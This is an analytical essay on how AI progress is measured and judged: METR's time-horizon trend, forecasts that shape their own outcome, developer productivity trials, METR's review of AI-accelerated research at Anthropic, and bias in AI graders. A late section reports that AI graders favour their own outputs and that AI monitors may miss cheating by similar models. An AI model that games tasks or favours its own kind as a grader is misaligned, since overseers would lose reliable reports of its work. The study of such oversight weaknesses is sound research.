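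The pace may have changed again since late 2025, but the evidence for this depends on which models are charted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development), Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit an unchanged pace with one step up at Claude Mythos. Including the company's internal models rules out that explanation and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

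How much progress appears to have accelerated also depends on the period used for comparison. According to Infobae, METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was a quarter faster than in those years, the acceleration would be 1.5 times instead of 1.9 times.

Progress since 2023 can reasonably be called steady in a limited sense. On scales where a constant doubling time appears as a straight line, ability on coding and mathematics tests has risen along a roughly straight line for reasoning models, and along a separate one for the models before them. A single straight line for the whole period fits most of the measures less well. Companies aiming to match the trend may have helped keep it straight, and none of these analyses can separate the effect of their efforts from regularity in the technology.

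Even this limited claim takes years to test. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, two models released six months apart should differ by 1.7 doublings. If each horizon is uncertain by one doubling either way and the errors are independent, the measured difference could be from 0.3 to 3.1 doublings, implying a doubling time between two and 20 months. For models released two years apart, the range narrows to between 3.0 and 4.6 months. In practice the errors partly cancel, because METR gives both models many of the same tasks, but a single impressive or disappointing release is still very weak evidence about whether the pace has changed.

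## When expecting steady progress helps to produce it

A thermometer that reads 20 degrees all winter may be stuck, in which case it is usually wrong, or it may be in a room with a thermostat. In the second case the reading is correct, but it isn't evidence that the weather was steady, and the room will get cold if the heating runs out of fuel.

Selective reporting or a convenient scale can make uneven AI progress look steady, just as a stuck thermometer gives the same reading even as the temperature changes. But people may also watch a trend and adjust their work to keep it going. The progress is then real, though some of its regularity comes from people's adjustments rather than from the technology.

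### Why records rise in small steps

Researchers can make progress steadier without intending to. A short online essay, *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, argues that they often stop improving a method once it beats the current record, which leaves the rest of the gain to later teams. The same incentive encourages a team with a minor idea to combine it with others until the total gain is large enough to publish.

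Suppose researchers publish one new record a year, and a gain of two points is enough:

| Year | Points that the year's new ideas could add | Rise in the record | Points left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Ideas arrive unevenly, but the record rises by two points every year. This smoothing adds no progress, since the ideas are worth 12 points in total and the record rises by the same amount. It does delay signs of a slowdown, because if researchers had run out of ideas after the first year, the record would still have risen by two points a year for two more years.

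The essay's example is batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. Removing it would have badly harmed the image models in use when the essay appeared. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error on ImageNet, with five guesses allowed, only from 4.94% to 4.82%. The essay attributes this small gain to the researchers having little reason to continue once they held the record. It cites ResNet, a later network design, as an exception that beat the record by a large margin.

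The batch normalization example is weak evidence because it is a single case and has another possible explanation. Later researchers designed their models around batch normalization, so those models may depend on it far more than models of its time could have benefited from it. Readers of the essay also objected that filling in a curve with small steps doesn't prevent an occasional large jump.

The incentive is probably weaker at today's AI companies, which sell their models and so gain from a big lead. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, doubled the previous record time horizon.

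### How Moore's law became a schedule

The steadiness of Moore's law was at first at least partly an artifact of how progress was measured, but later the expectation of steady progress helped to produce it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who went on to co-found Intel, drew a line through five points and predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year until 1975. His prediction proved quite accurate. In 1975 he forecast that the number would double about every two years instead.

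Mollick (2006) argues in *Establishing Moore's Law* that such revisions made several different laws look like a single accurate one. Moore's 1975 chart also had no points for 1965 to 1968, because few chips from those years came close to what the technology allowed. Including them would have made the line much less regular. Nobody was using the trend as a guide yet, and Moore later doubted that anyone in 1975 had been planning a business around it.

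Competition from Japan changed this around 1980. American companies ran into delays with the 64K generation of memory chips, which in earlier years would have made the whole generation late and slowed the curve. But Japanese companies delivered on time, almost two years before most of the Americans. The Americans were late because they had tried to get ahead by using techniques meant for the following generation. Companies therefore lost money by moving faster than the curve as well as by falling behind it. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months.

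The industry then wrote the expected pace into roadmaps. Semiconductor Digest describes a national roadmap from 1994, which became international in 1999, as an industry-standard version of Moore's law. It gave makers of materials and equipment a common timetable. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and close associates set up these roadmaps to control the direction and pace of innovation, which also helped Intel dominate the industry.

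Companies could also change the pace. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* quotes Moore on the decision to release a new generation of chip technology every two years instead of three: "We changed the slope." IBM increased the density of its hard disks by about 25% a year for decades, doubling it roughly every three years, which kept its profits comfortable. When rivals with smaller disks began improving faster, IBM ordered an increase of 60% a year, a doubling every 18 months.

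However, ambition can't explain everything. Disk density began growing exponentially in 1956, long before anybody named the trend. Battery makers would profit from a Moore's law for energy density, but they don't have one. The Technium concludes that the physics of a technology determines whether such a trend is possible, while money and policy affect its slope. That seems right for chips, although the argument relies on a list of trends that lasted.

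The writer Scott Alexander drew a general puzzle from this history in Slate Star Codex's *Does Reality Drive Straight Lines On Graphs* (2019). If a clean-air law achieved nothing because pollution fell equally fast before and after it, as people sometimes argue, then no invention ever mattered to Moore's law, because none changed the trend.

Alexander argued that a trend that companies steer behaves like a control system. After a breakthrough, companies can put less effort into other improvements, and after a setback they spend more. An invention then changes costs but not the trend, just as a cold night changes a heated room's fuel bill but not its temperature. Alexander didn't know how to distinguish such a system from a trend that would have continued without steering.

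### Forecasts that change their own outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. A survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so change what happened.

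In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon found a way out. Let ŷ be the published forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome that follows once people have reacted to it. A forecast y* comes true if

y* = R(y*)

Such a forecast, called a fixed point, always exists if outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in the outcome. The outcome can't be below the forecast at ŷ = 0 or above it at ŷ = 1, so the two must be equal for some ŷ from 0 to 1.

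Suppose AI would manage one doubling of the time horizon a year if forecasters expected none, and every doubling they predict attracts enough money and effort to add half a doubling:

R(ŷ) = 1 + 0.5ŷ

The fixed point, where the forecast equals the outcome, is two doublings. If forecasters start by predicting four, they get three. If they then predict three, they get 2.5, and if they keep predicting the previous result, the outcomes approach two. After a few years their forecasts will look excellent, although half of the progress they predict happens because they predict it.

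Suppose the technology becomes harder to improve, so that the 1 in the formula falls to 0.5. If forecasts had no effect, progress would halve at once. With their effect, a forecast of two doublings leads to 1.5 in the first year, followed by 1.25 in the second and 1.125 in the third. Progress still halves eventually, but expectations from better years make the slowdown gradual.

There can also be more than one fixed point. If investors would fund rapid progress when they expected it, and would cause a stall by withdrawing their money when they expected one, whichever forecast they believed would come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish two ways to predict well, learning how the world works and steering it towards the prediction. A good forecasting record doesn't show which of them produced it.

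Other predictions make themselves less likely to come true. Drivers who hear that a road is clear will fill it, and a forecast of dangerously fast AI progress could lead governments to slow that progress down.

### Who steers by AI's charts

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time-horizon scores, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of continuing the trend. The competition is plausible, but the motive for the spending is hard to verify, because companies would also build data centres to serve paying customers.

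Some investors cite the chart. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who made one of METR's tasks, quotes the venture capital firm Sequoia, which in January 2026 called the performance of agents on long tasks the one exponential curve to bet on. Sequoia projected from METR's seven-month doubling that agents could reliably do a year of expert work by 2034. The essay argues that the chart, like Moore's law, both predicts progress and causes it. The essay gives good evidence that investors noticed the chart, but none that they would have invested less without it.

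Companies may also improve what the chart measures without caring about the chart. METR (2026) notes that anything a computer can grade can also serve as a training environment for reinforcement learning. To avoid overstating the models' abilities, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies build for training, which is hard. In *Straight lines on graphs*, METR's Joel Becker suspects that this overlap between training and test tasks explains part of the faster trend since 2024. On this view, training on huge amounts of text improves all abilities together, with a doubling perhaps every six months, and companies can add extra progress in fields they choose. They have chosen software and AI research, which METR also measures.

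*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's early task set took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that the topics of these tasks were public. If a company trained its model on similar problems, even by accident, and the model completed three more of the tasks as a result, its success rate in that range would rise by 21 percentage points.

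This would be an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating performative prediction as just a new name for Goodhart's law. If Sequoia's money makes models better at all kinds of work, the forecast has changed the outcome but the chart is still accurate. If companies train on near-copies of METR's tasks, the chart becomes misleading.

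AI can also speed up AI research, which METR believes is already happening at Anthropic. This is a different kind of feedback because it doesn't depend on anyone charting AI progress.

### Telling steering from regularity

If people are keeping AI's trend steady, several things should look different from a trend that is regular by itself:

| Where to look | If people steer the trend | If the trend is regular by itself |
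|---|---|---|
| Years before anyone drew the line | Less regular progress | Equally regular progress |
| Tests that nobody targets | Slower or less regular progress | Similar progress |
| Spending after a disappointing year | Rises until progress recovers | Need not change |
| After a public target changes | Progress follows the new target | Progress keeps its old pace |

The main objection to steering is that the trend came before the chart. METR published its line in March 2025, when every model on it was already out. The line begins in 2019, before today's well-funded race between AI companies. METR's staff weren't aiming for a straight line either. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told the New York Times, in the article that The Indian Express carried, that they had not expected such a clear trend.

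This rules out the chart itself as a cause of the original trend, but the early record is too sparse to show much regularity. METR says it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. A line from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 72 months later, gives a doubling time of 5.7 months in the first case and 7.1 in the second. The average pace is therefore fairly certain, but it is much less certain that progress was steady from year to year, because there are only a few models between GPT-2 and 2023. Researchers in those years were also competing for benchmark records, even if they had no time horizons to compare.

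Companies don't seem to have held the trend to a schedule since 2025. The chipmakers' roadmap set out what suppliers had to deliver and when, and firms suffered if they got ahead of it or fell behind. AI companies share no schedule, and time horizons have grown much faster than the published line. A race between companies could explain the faster pace, as it did when rivals forced IBM to speed up. But the acceleration began in 2024, before METR published its chart, so the chart can't have started it, though it may have helped to sustain it.

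Tests that companies don't target give mixed evidence. Ho and colleagues found only a small and statistically insignificant advantage on the benchmarks that companies report. On WeirdML, which companies have probably not trained for, a single straight line fitted progress best, while the other measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. These results suggest that targeting is not needed for steady progress but may have contributed to the acceleration. WeirdML is only one benchmark, and no test is fully independent of what companies choose to work on.

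The best evidence would come from an interruption, such as a chip shortage that held back training for a year. If growth in time horizons slowed in proportion, the trend would depend directly on computing power. If companies moved staff and money around and the trend continued unchanged, that would look like a control system, with companies adjusting their efforts to keep progress steady.

### When the money or the target changes

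Progress that people steer is still progress on whatever they measure. Chips did become denser, and computers improved enormously as a result. But a trend that people sustain with growing effort can stop with little warning.

Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon costs $1 billion, each further doubling costs twice as much as the last, and investors will pay up to $100 billion for a single doubling. They will pay $64 billion for the seventh doubling but not $128 billion for the eighth. The chart will show seven equal steps and then a break, which anyone following the costs could have predicted. For a steered trend, the cost of each doubling is therefore a better warning sign than the shape of the line.

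Chip prices fell unusually fast in the mid-1990s. A contributor to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) examined the institutions behind the industry's technical advances and argued that prices were unlikely to keep falling that fast.

A trend can also end because people stop caring about it. The number of pixels in digital cameras grew exponentially for about a decade, until buyers had enough and began to want faster sensors and better pictures in low light. Becker notes that AI companies could likewise shift their efforts away from software. Time horizons on METR's tasks might then level off while AI kept improving at other work.

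## How people with a stake in AI judge its progress

AI companies judge AI progress partly by asking their own staff how much faster AI makes them work. These answers can mislead. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Programmers who felt faster

The trial ran from February to June 2025. According to Second Thoughts, 16 experienced open-source developers picked tasks from their own to-do lists and split the large ones into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each of the 246 tasks would take under normal conditions and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers recorded their screens and reported their working time. After each task with AI, they also estimated how much time the AI had saved.

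METR compared the actual times with the forecasts. The developers made the forecasts before they knew whether they could use AI on a task, so a difference between the two groups of tasks should come from AI or from chance.

Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the results. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) gives an interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so its size is uncertain, but even the low end is far from a 20% saving.

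With a 19% slowdown, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 with it. A developer who believes that AI saved 20% must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. The developers knew roughly how long they had worked, but they misjudged how long the same task would have taken without AI. Experience did little to correct this mistake because they never did the same task both ways.

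The developers in the trial had no obvious financial interest in AI looking good, so the trial doesn't show that money distorts judgement. In IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, Nate Rush of METR said the study can't yet explain the gap between what the developers believed and the measured result. One participant, Quentin Anthony, compared AI to a button with a small chance of solving the whole problem at once, and said it is more fun to keep pressing the button than to do the work by hand. Time may feel shorter when people enjoy what they're doing.

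Outsiders were even further off. Economics experts predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. If a professional stake in AI had driven the error, the machine-learning experts should have been more optimistic. This is only one comparison, and both groups had read the same enthusiastic press, but it suggests that a shared expectation can mislead people about as much as a professional stake does.

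METR (2025) calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one specific setting. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and knew them very well, which left AI less to contribute. The trial is therefore better evidence about people's judgement than about what later tools can do.

### The developers who stayed away

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks, and METR again chose at random which tasks they could use AI for.

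| Experiment | Effect of AI on working time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

At face value, the new data show that AI had started to help the returning developers, although both of the later confidence intervals include no effect. But METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier.

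One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The study paid $50 an hour, so the developer would have earned $1,000 for doing such a task by hand and $100 for doing it with AI, but still didn't want to risk having to do it by hand.

This kind of selection hides progress and can even reverse the measured trend. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks. AI shortens 60 of them by 10% and the other 40 by 60%, so the true saving is 30%. If the developer withholds 30 of those 40 tasks from the experiment, the measured saving is only 17%. A year later, better tools shorten the same 40 tasks by 80%, and the developer withholds all of them. The true saving has risen to 38%, but the measured saving has fallen to 10%.

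Other faults in the experiment probably biased the results in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that METR had assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, work without AI would look quicker than it was. Some also ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on another, which made it hard to measure how long either took.

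METR concludes that its estimates are likely a lower bound for these developers. That seems right, but it assumes the developers could tell which tasks AI would speed up most, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they could. If their guesses about individual tasks were no better than chance, withholding the tasks they expected AI to speed up most would not have biased the result. Turning down paid work is stronger evidence of a belief than a survey answer is, but it isn't evidence that the belief is correct.

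In a METR survey from May 2026, the median self-reported speed-up was threefold, while the median gain in the value of people's work was between 1.4-fold and twofold, depending on the question. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027. These three figures are a memory, a current impression and a forecast, all from the same people at the same time. Anyone who believes that AI improves steadily would produce a similar series without having observed a steady trend. METR's trial was also measuring a slowdown in March 2025, though it studied different people and measured time instead of value.

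METR gives reasons to think these answers may be too high. One is that its own staff gave lower answers. They may have been more careful because they knew about the trial, or AI may help less with their work.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most important study of a company's progress relied partly on such self-reports. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to the extracts in thezvi, the researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, counts of code written and staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews.

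The 1.9-fold acceleration found on Anthropic's own capability index has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, a rough doubling of the pace on well-specified tasks, has a wider range, 1.3 to 3. The wider range is more useful because an interval for the slope of an index does not account for doubts about the index itself.

The estimate had been 1.7 without the newest unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4) that finished training between July and October. In this case, a chart restricted to public models left out some progress. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, because 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval.

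Anthropic also controls how its index is calculated. When it released Claude Opus 4.8, it calculated the new model's index value from 11 tests instead of the usual 25. abstatisticalconsulting notes in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* that this slightly shifted the values for all the models. The choice of starting date can matter far more. In April, Anthropic had calculated how much progress sped up with its Mythos Preview model. The pace had risen 1.9-fold if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, but more than fourfold if it began with Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. METR's starting date of October 2025 is close to the earlier of these, which gives the more cautious estimate.

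METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though this figure is very uncertain. On that estimate, progress without AI's help would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

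METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within a year, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no major obstacle. It isn't confident about this, because its view of these obstacles changed several times as new information arrived. METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, which counts in favour of the assessment as a whole. Its researchers may have made mistakes, but the twofold speed-up they found probably wasn't the result of looking for one.

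### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls and interviews, those who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express adds that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Respondents had put little effort into them, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. The figure also covers only people using the best internal model, and an informal poll probably attracts those with something impressive to report.

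Overestimation on the scale of the 2025 trial would not be enough to discredit the figure. The developers in that trial thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI, when the true figure was 0.84, so they were too high by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 12 by 1.5 still leaves eight. METR's point about individuals and companies explains more. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes faster by

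speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With *s* = 12, the whole job goes twice as fast when *f* is about 55%. So staff could be right that AI makes them 12 times as fast at the things they use it for, while the company moves only twice as fast. With the same *f*, if AI made them six times as fast at those things, the company would move 1.8 times as fast. The speed-up that staff report can therefore double while the company's speed rises by less than 10%.

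Counting code doesn't rely on anyone's impressions, but it has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited the figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

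Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, he found that a researcher's total output more than doubled in every standard economic model he tried. The size of the gain depends on how much of research is coding. In one common type of model, where code has a weight of one half and other work stays the same, eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or 2.8. With a weight of one third, output only doubles. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. According to a note at the top of the piece, Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did, so Anthropic's model helped to verify an estimate of how useful Anthropic's models are.

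Safety researchers don't always believe the highest figure either. Anthropic had earlier estimated a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean the company valued its AI tools as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast without them, including in meetings and when thinking. The essay describes this as very unlikely, and says that believing it would mean expecting powerful AI much sooner.

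### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the key evidence before publication. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews.ch) prints part of the report in German, including METR's statement that it could still freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. The public therefore knows what METR concluded but can't check most of the reasons for it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

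Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

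If that is the real reason, the missing evidence mostly concerns things that worked, and the case for acceleration is weaker in the public report than in the full one. thezvi reads it this way, which is a reasonable guess, but METR also says that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret the evidence. Some of the missing pages may be ambiguous, and readers can't tell how many.

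A company can also influence such a report before the redaction stage. Anthropic turned down a small number of METR's requests for data. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. They were probably the best people to do this, since METR considers them the company's leading experts on the question. But an outside evaluator who depends on a company's own experts will tend to hear their interpretation first, even if everyone is honest.

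Anthropic was about to sell shares, which might have given it a reason to exaggerate its progress, but there is some evidence that its public statements understated it. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. It was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests were close to saturation. KSL reports that METR read both the public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

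### A survey that counted a missing answer as a no

In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier staff survey by Anthropic. The survey supported the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research and development.

METR replied that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It considered the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing of the questions problematic. METR's own research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic's summary of the results had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR could check details like this because Anthropic had shared the list of questions and information about its follow-up with participants, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"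 section*.

The small sample probably mattered more than the miscounted answer. Suppose a company surveys 15 of its researchers and all of them say that a model couldn't replace a colleague. If the 15 are a random sample, up to 18% of the company's researchers could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level. If one of the 15 didn't answer, leaving 14 responses, the limit rises only to 19%. A miscount is still worth reporting because it shows how a person who expects a "no" might fill in a blank.

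METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

The two cases are a useful check for bias at METR. In May it dismissed a staff survey that made AI look safe, and in November it gave very little weight to staff polls that made AI look extremely powerful. An assessor who wanted to raise the alarm would have been stricter with the May survey than with the November polls.

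### What an interest proves

An assessor's stake in AI progress changes how strongly their statements count as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. A disinterested assessor is right 90% of the time, whether progress is fast or slow. An assessor who profits from fast progress almost always reports it when it is happening, but also reports it half the time when it isn't. A report of fast progress should raise the reader's confidence in it to 90% if it comes from the disinterested assessor, but only to about 67% if it comes from the one who profits.

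| Assessor | Says "fast" when progress is fast | Says "fast" when progress is slow | Chance that progress is fast after the verdict "fast" | Chance that progress is fast after the verdict "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Profits from fast progress | 98% | 50% | 66% | 4% |
| Says "fast" whatever happens | 100% | 100% | 50% | – |

When an assessor with a stake in fast progress says "fast", that is weaker evidence than the same answer from a disinterested assessor, but it is still evidence. Even an assessor who always says "fast" only leaves the reader at the 50% they started with, and gives them no reason to believe that progress is slow. An interest is therefore a reason to check a claim, but a reason to disbelieve it only if the assessor is more likely to make the claim when it is false. As the last column shows, when people who profit from fast progress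 say that progress is slow, their statement is stronger evidence than a neutral person's.

Applying the table to a real assessor requires knowing which verdict serves their interest, and for Anthropic this is far from clear. Fast progress should please investors, and it supports the call that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September for the industry to slow down. But evidence of dangerous speed could bring regulation and trigger obligations under Anthropic's own safety policy, so the company also benefits if progress doesn't look dangerously fast. Someone who distrusts Anthropic can explain a high estimate as marketing and a low one as concealment, so the company's motives don't help to decide which estimate is right.

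Groups that work on AI safety also have an interest, because people give them money when AI looks dangerous. METR's *Updates* records that METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, partly to track AI that speeds up its own development. Three months later, METR reported that such a speed-up was probably under way. Its financial interest is a good reason to examine the report closely, but the redactions make that difficult. However, METR also published the finding of a 19% slowdown, which made AI look less threatening, and declined to present its follow-up as proof that AI now speeds developers up.

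A record of publishing unwelcome results is reassuring, but outsiders cannot count the ones an organisation kept to itself. An evaluator also benefits from publishing an occasional unwelcome result, because doing so earns it a reputation for honesty.

Claims by critics of AI should be judged the same way. In IBM's article on the trial, PJ Hagerty, who promotes AI for IBM, says that the promise of higher productivity comes from AI companies and executives trying to profit from hype. The same page advertises IBM's own AI coding assistant. If a motive were enough reason to dismiss a claim, readers would have to dismiss both the AI companies' claims and Hagerty's criticism of them, and would learn nothing about coding tools from either.

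Checking Naam's comparison of METR's chart with company data yields useful objections about the companies' tasks and how each side measured human time. These objections would hold even if Naam's newsletter had no subscribers. A sceptic who quotes the 19% slowdown without mentioning the follow-up is as selective as an enthusiast who quotes the twelvefold gain without METR's warning.

### AI models that grade AI models

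AI models can be biased graders even though they have no financial stake in the results. Companies and researchers increasingly use them to score essays, summaries and other answers that a simple program can't mark, and several studies have found that they rate text like their own more highly.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared AI graders with human ones. GPT-4's answers had a win rate about 10% higher when GPT-4 judged them than when humans did, and the win rate of Anthropic's first Claude model was about 25% higher when it judged its own answers. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the graders also favoured some other models, so the researchers couldn't establish that self-preference was the cause.

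Later work made a stronger case. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) trained models to recognise their own summaries and found that the better a model became at this, the more it favoured its own summaries. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that graders also give higher scores to other models that make similar mistakes to their own, even after controlling for those models' capability.

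The effect on a chart of progress would depend on which model does the grading. Suppose four successive models from one company have true quality scores of 50, 55, 60 and 65, and each model, when grading, adds four points to its own score and two to the scores of the models just before and after it.

| Who grades | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 5, 5, 5 |
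| Each model grades itself | 54 | 59 | 64 | 69 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Model 1 grades all four | 54 | 57 | 60 | 65 | 3, 3, 5 |
| Model 4 grades all four | 50 | 55 | 62 | 69 | 5, 7, 7 |

Self-grading gives the right trend here, even though it sounds like the worst arrangement, because every model receives the same bonus. An old grader makes progress look slower than it is, while the newest grader makes steady progress look as if it sped up. This last error matters because replacing an old grader with the best available one and rescoring the older models seems like good practice.

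The bonus may also change over time. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, AI graders will score each new generation higher partly because it resembles them more. Having each model grade itself might not avoid the problem, because newer models may also be better at recognising their own work. But better graders may also detect errors that earlier ones missed, which would lower new models' scores and hide progress.

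So far this probably has little effect on the best-known charts. Most of the benchmarks behind them have answers that a program can check, and when METR uses AI to look for cheating, human reviewers examine the runs it flags. But they may not see runs that the AI failed to flag. If a model is worse at spotting tricks that it would use itself, some cheating by similar models will count as success. The problem is likely to grow as assessors turn to long, open-ended tasks, because human grading is most expensive for those.

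## Methods for detecting and correcting the biases

If a second AI model regrades the same answers and the ranking changes, the difference must come from the graders. Similar checks exist for most of the other biases. Assessors can apply some to old records, but others work only if people choose the tasks, the curve or the graders before anyone knows the results.

| Method | Bias it addresses | What it cannot detect |
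|---|---|---|
| Hindcasting | Curves that people chose because they fit the past | A kind of change that the test period doesn't contain |
| Linking old and new tests | Trends that come from a change of tasks | Faults that both tests share |
| Reweighting, selection models and bounds | Missing people, tasks or models | How the missing cases really turned out |
| Sampling from real work | Tasks chosen because they are easy to test | Work that nobody records |
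| Private and new tests | Training on the answers | Training on similar tasks |
| Advance registration | Picking the neatest measure or curve | A poor measure that was registered honestly |
| Sealed forecasts with scores | Fame after one lucky success | Skill at forecasts nobody can check yet |
| Blind grading | Graders' expectations and favouritism | Mistakes that don't depend on whose work it is |
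| Joint studies by opponents | Each side's choice of evidence | Errors that both sides make |

### Forecasting from a past date

People may pick a curve because it happens to fit the past. A hindcast guards against this by giving a forecasting method only the data up to a past date and scoring its predictions against what followed.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, hindcast the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

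y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is random noise with a standard deviation of K. A forecaster estimates μ from the last *m* yearly changes and extends the trend from the latest cost.

After τ years, the forecast will be wrong for two reasons. New noise has built up, with a variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ was also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster has repeated that mistake for τ years, which adds K²τ²/m. Together,

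variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With 12 yearly changes and a forecast 12 years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is K²(12 + 12), where K² is the variance of the yearly noise. This is twice the variance from future noise alone. For a forecast three years ahead, estimating the trend from the same record adds only 25% to the variance from noise. The forecaster must also estimate K. When the squared error is measured in units of the estimated K², this multiplies its expected value by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where *m* is the number of yearly changes. The factor is about 1.2 when *m* is 12 and 2 when *m* is 5.

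Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, and a version of the model that allowed for this matched the errors well.

Because AI's modern record is so short, the formula gives wide margins of error. Suppose the time horizon has doubled twice a year for six years, with yearly noise of 0.7 doublings. For a forecast three years ahead, the formula gives a typical error of 1.5 doublings, and uncertainty about K raises this to 1.9. The central forecast would be a 64-fold increase, but a result four times higher or lower would not be surprising.

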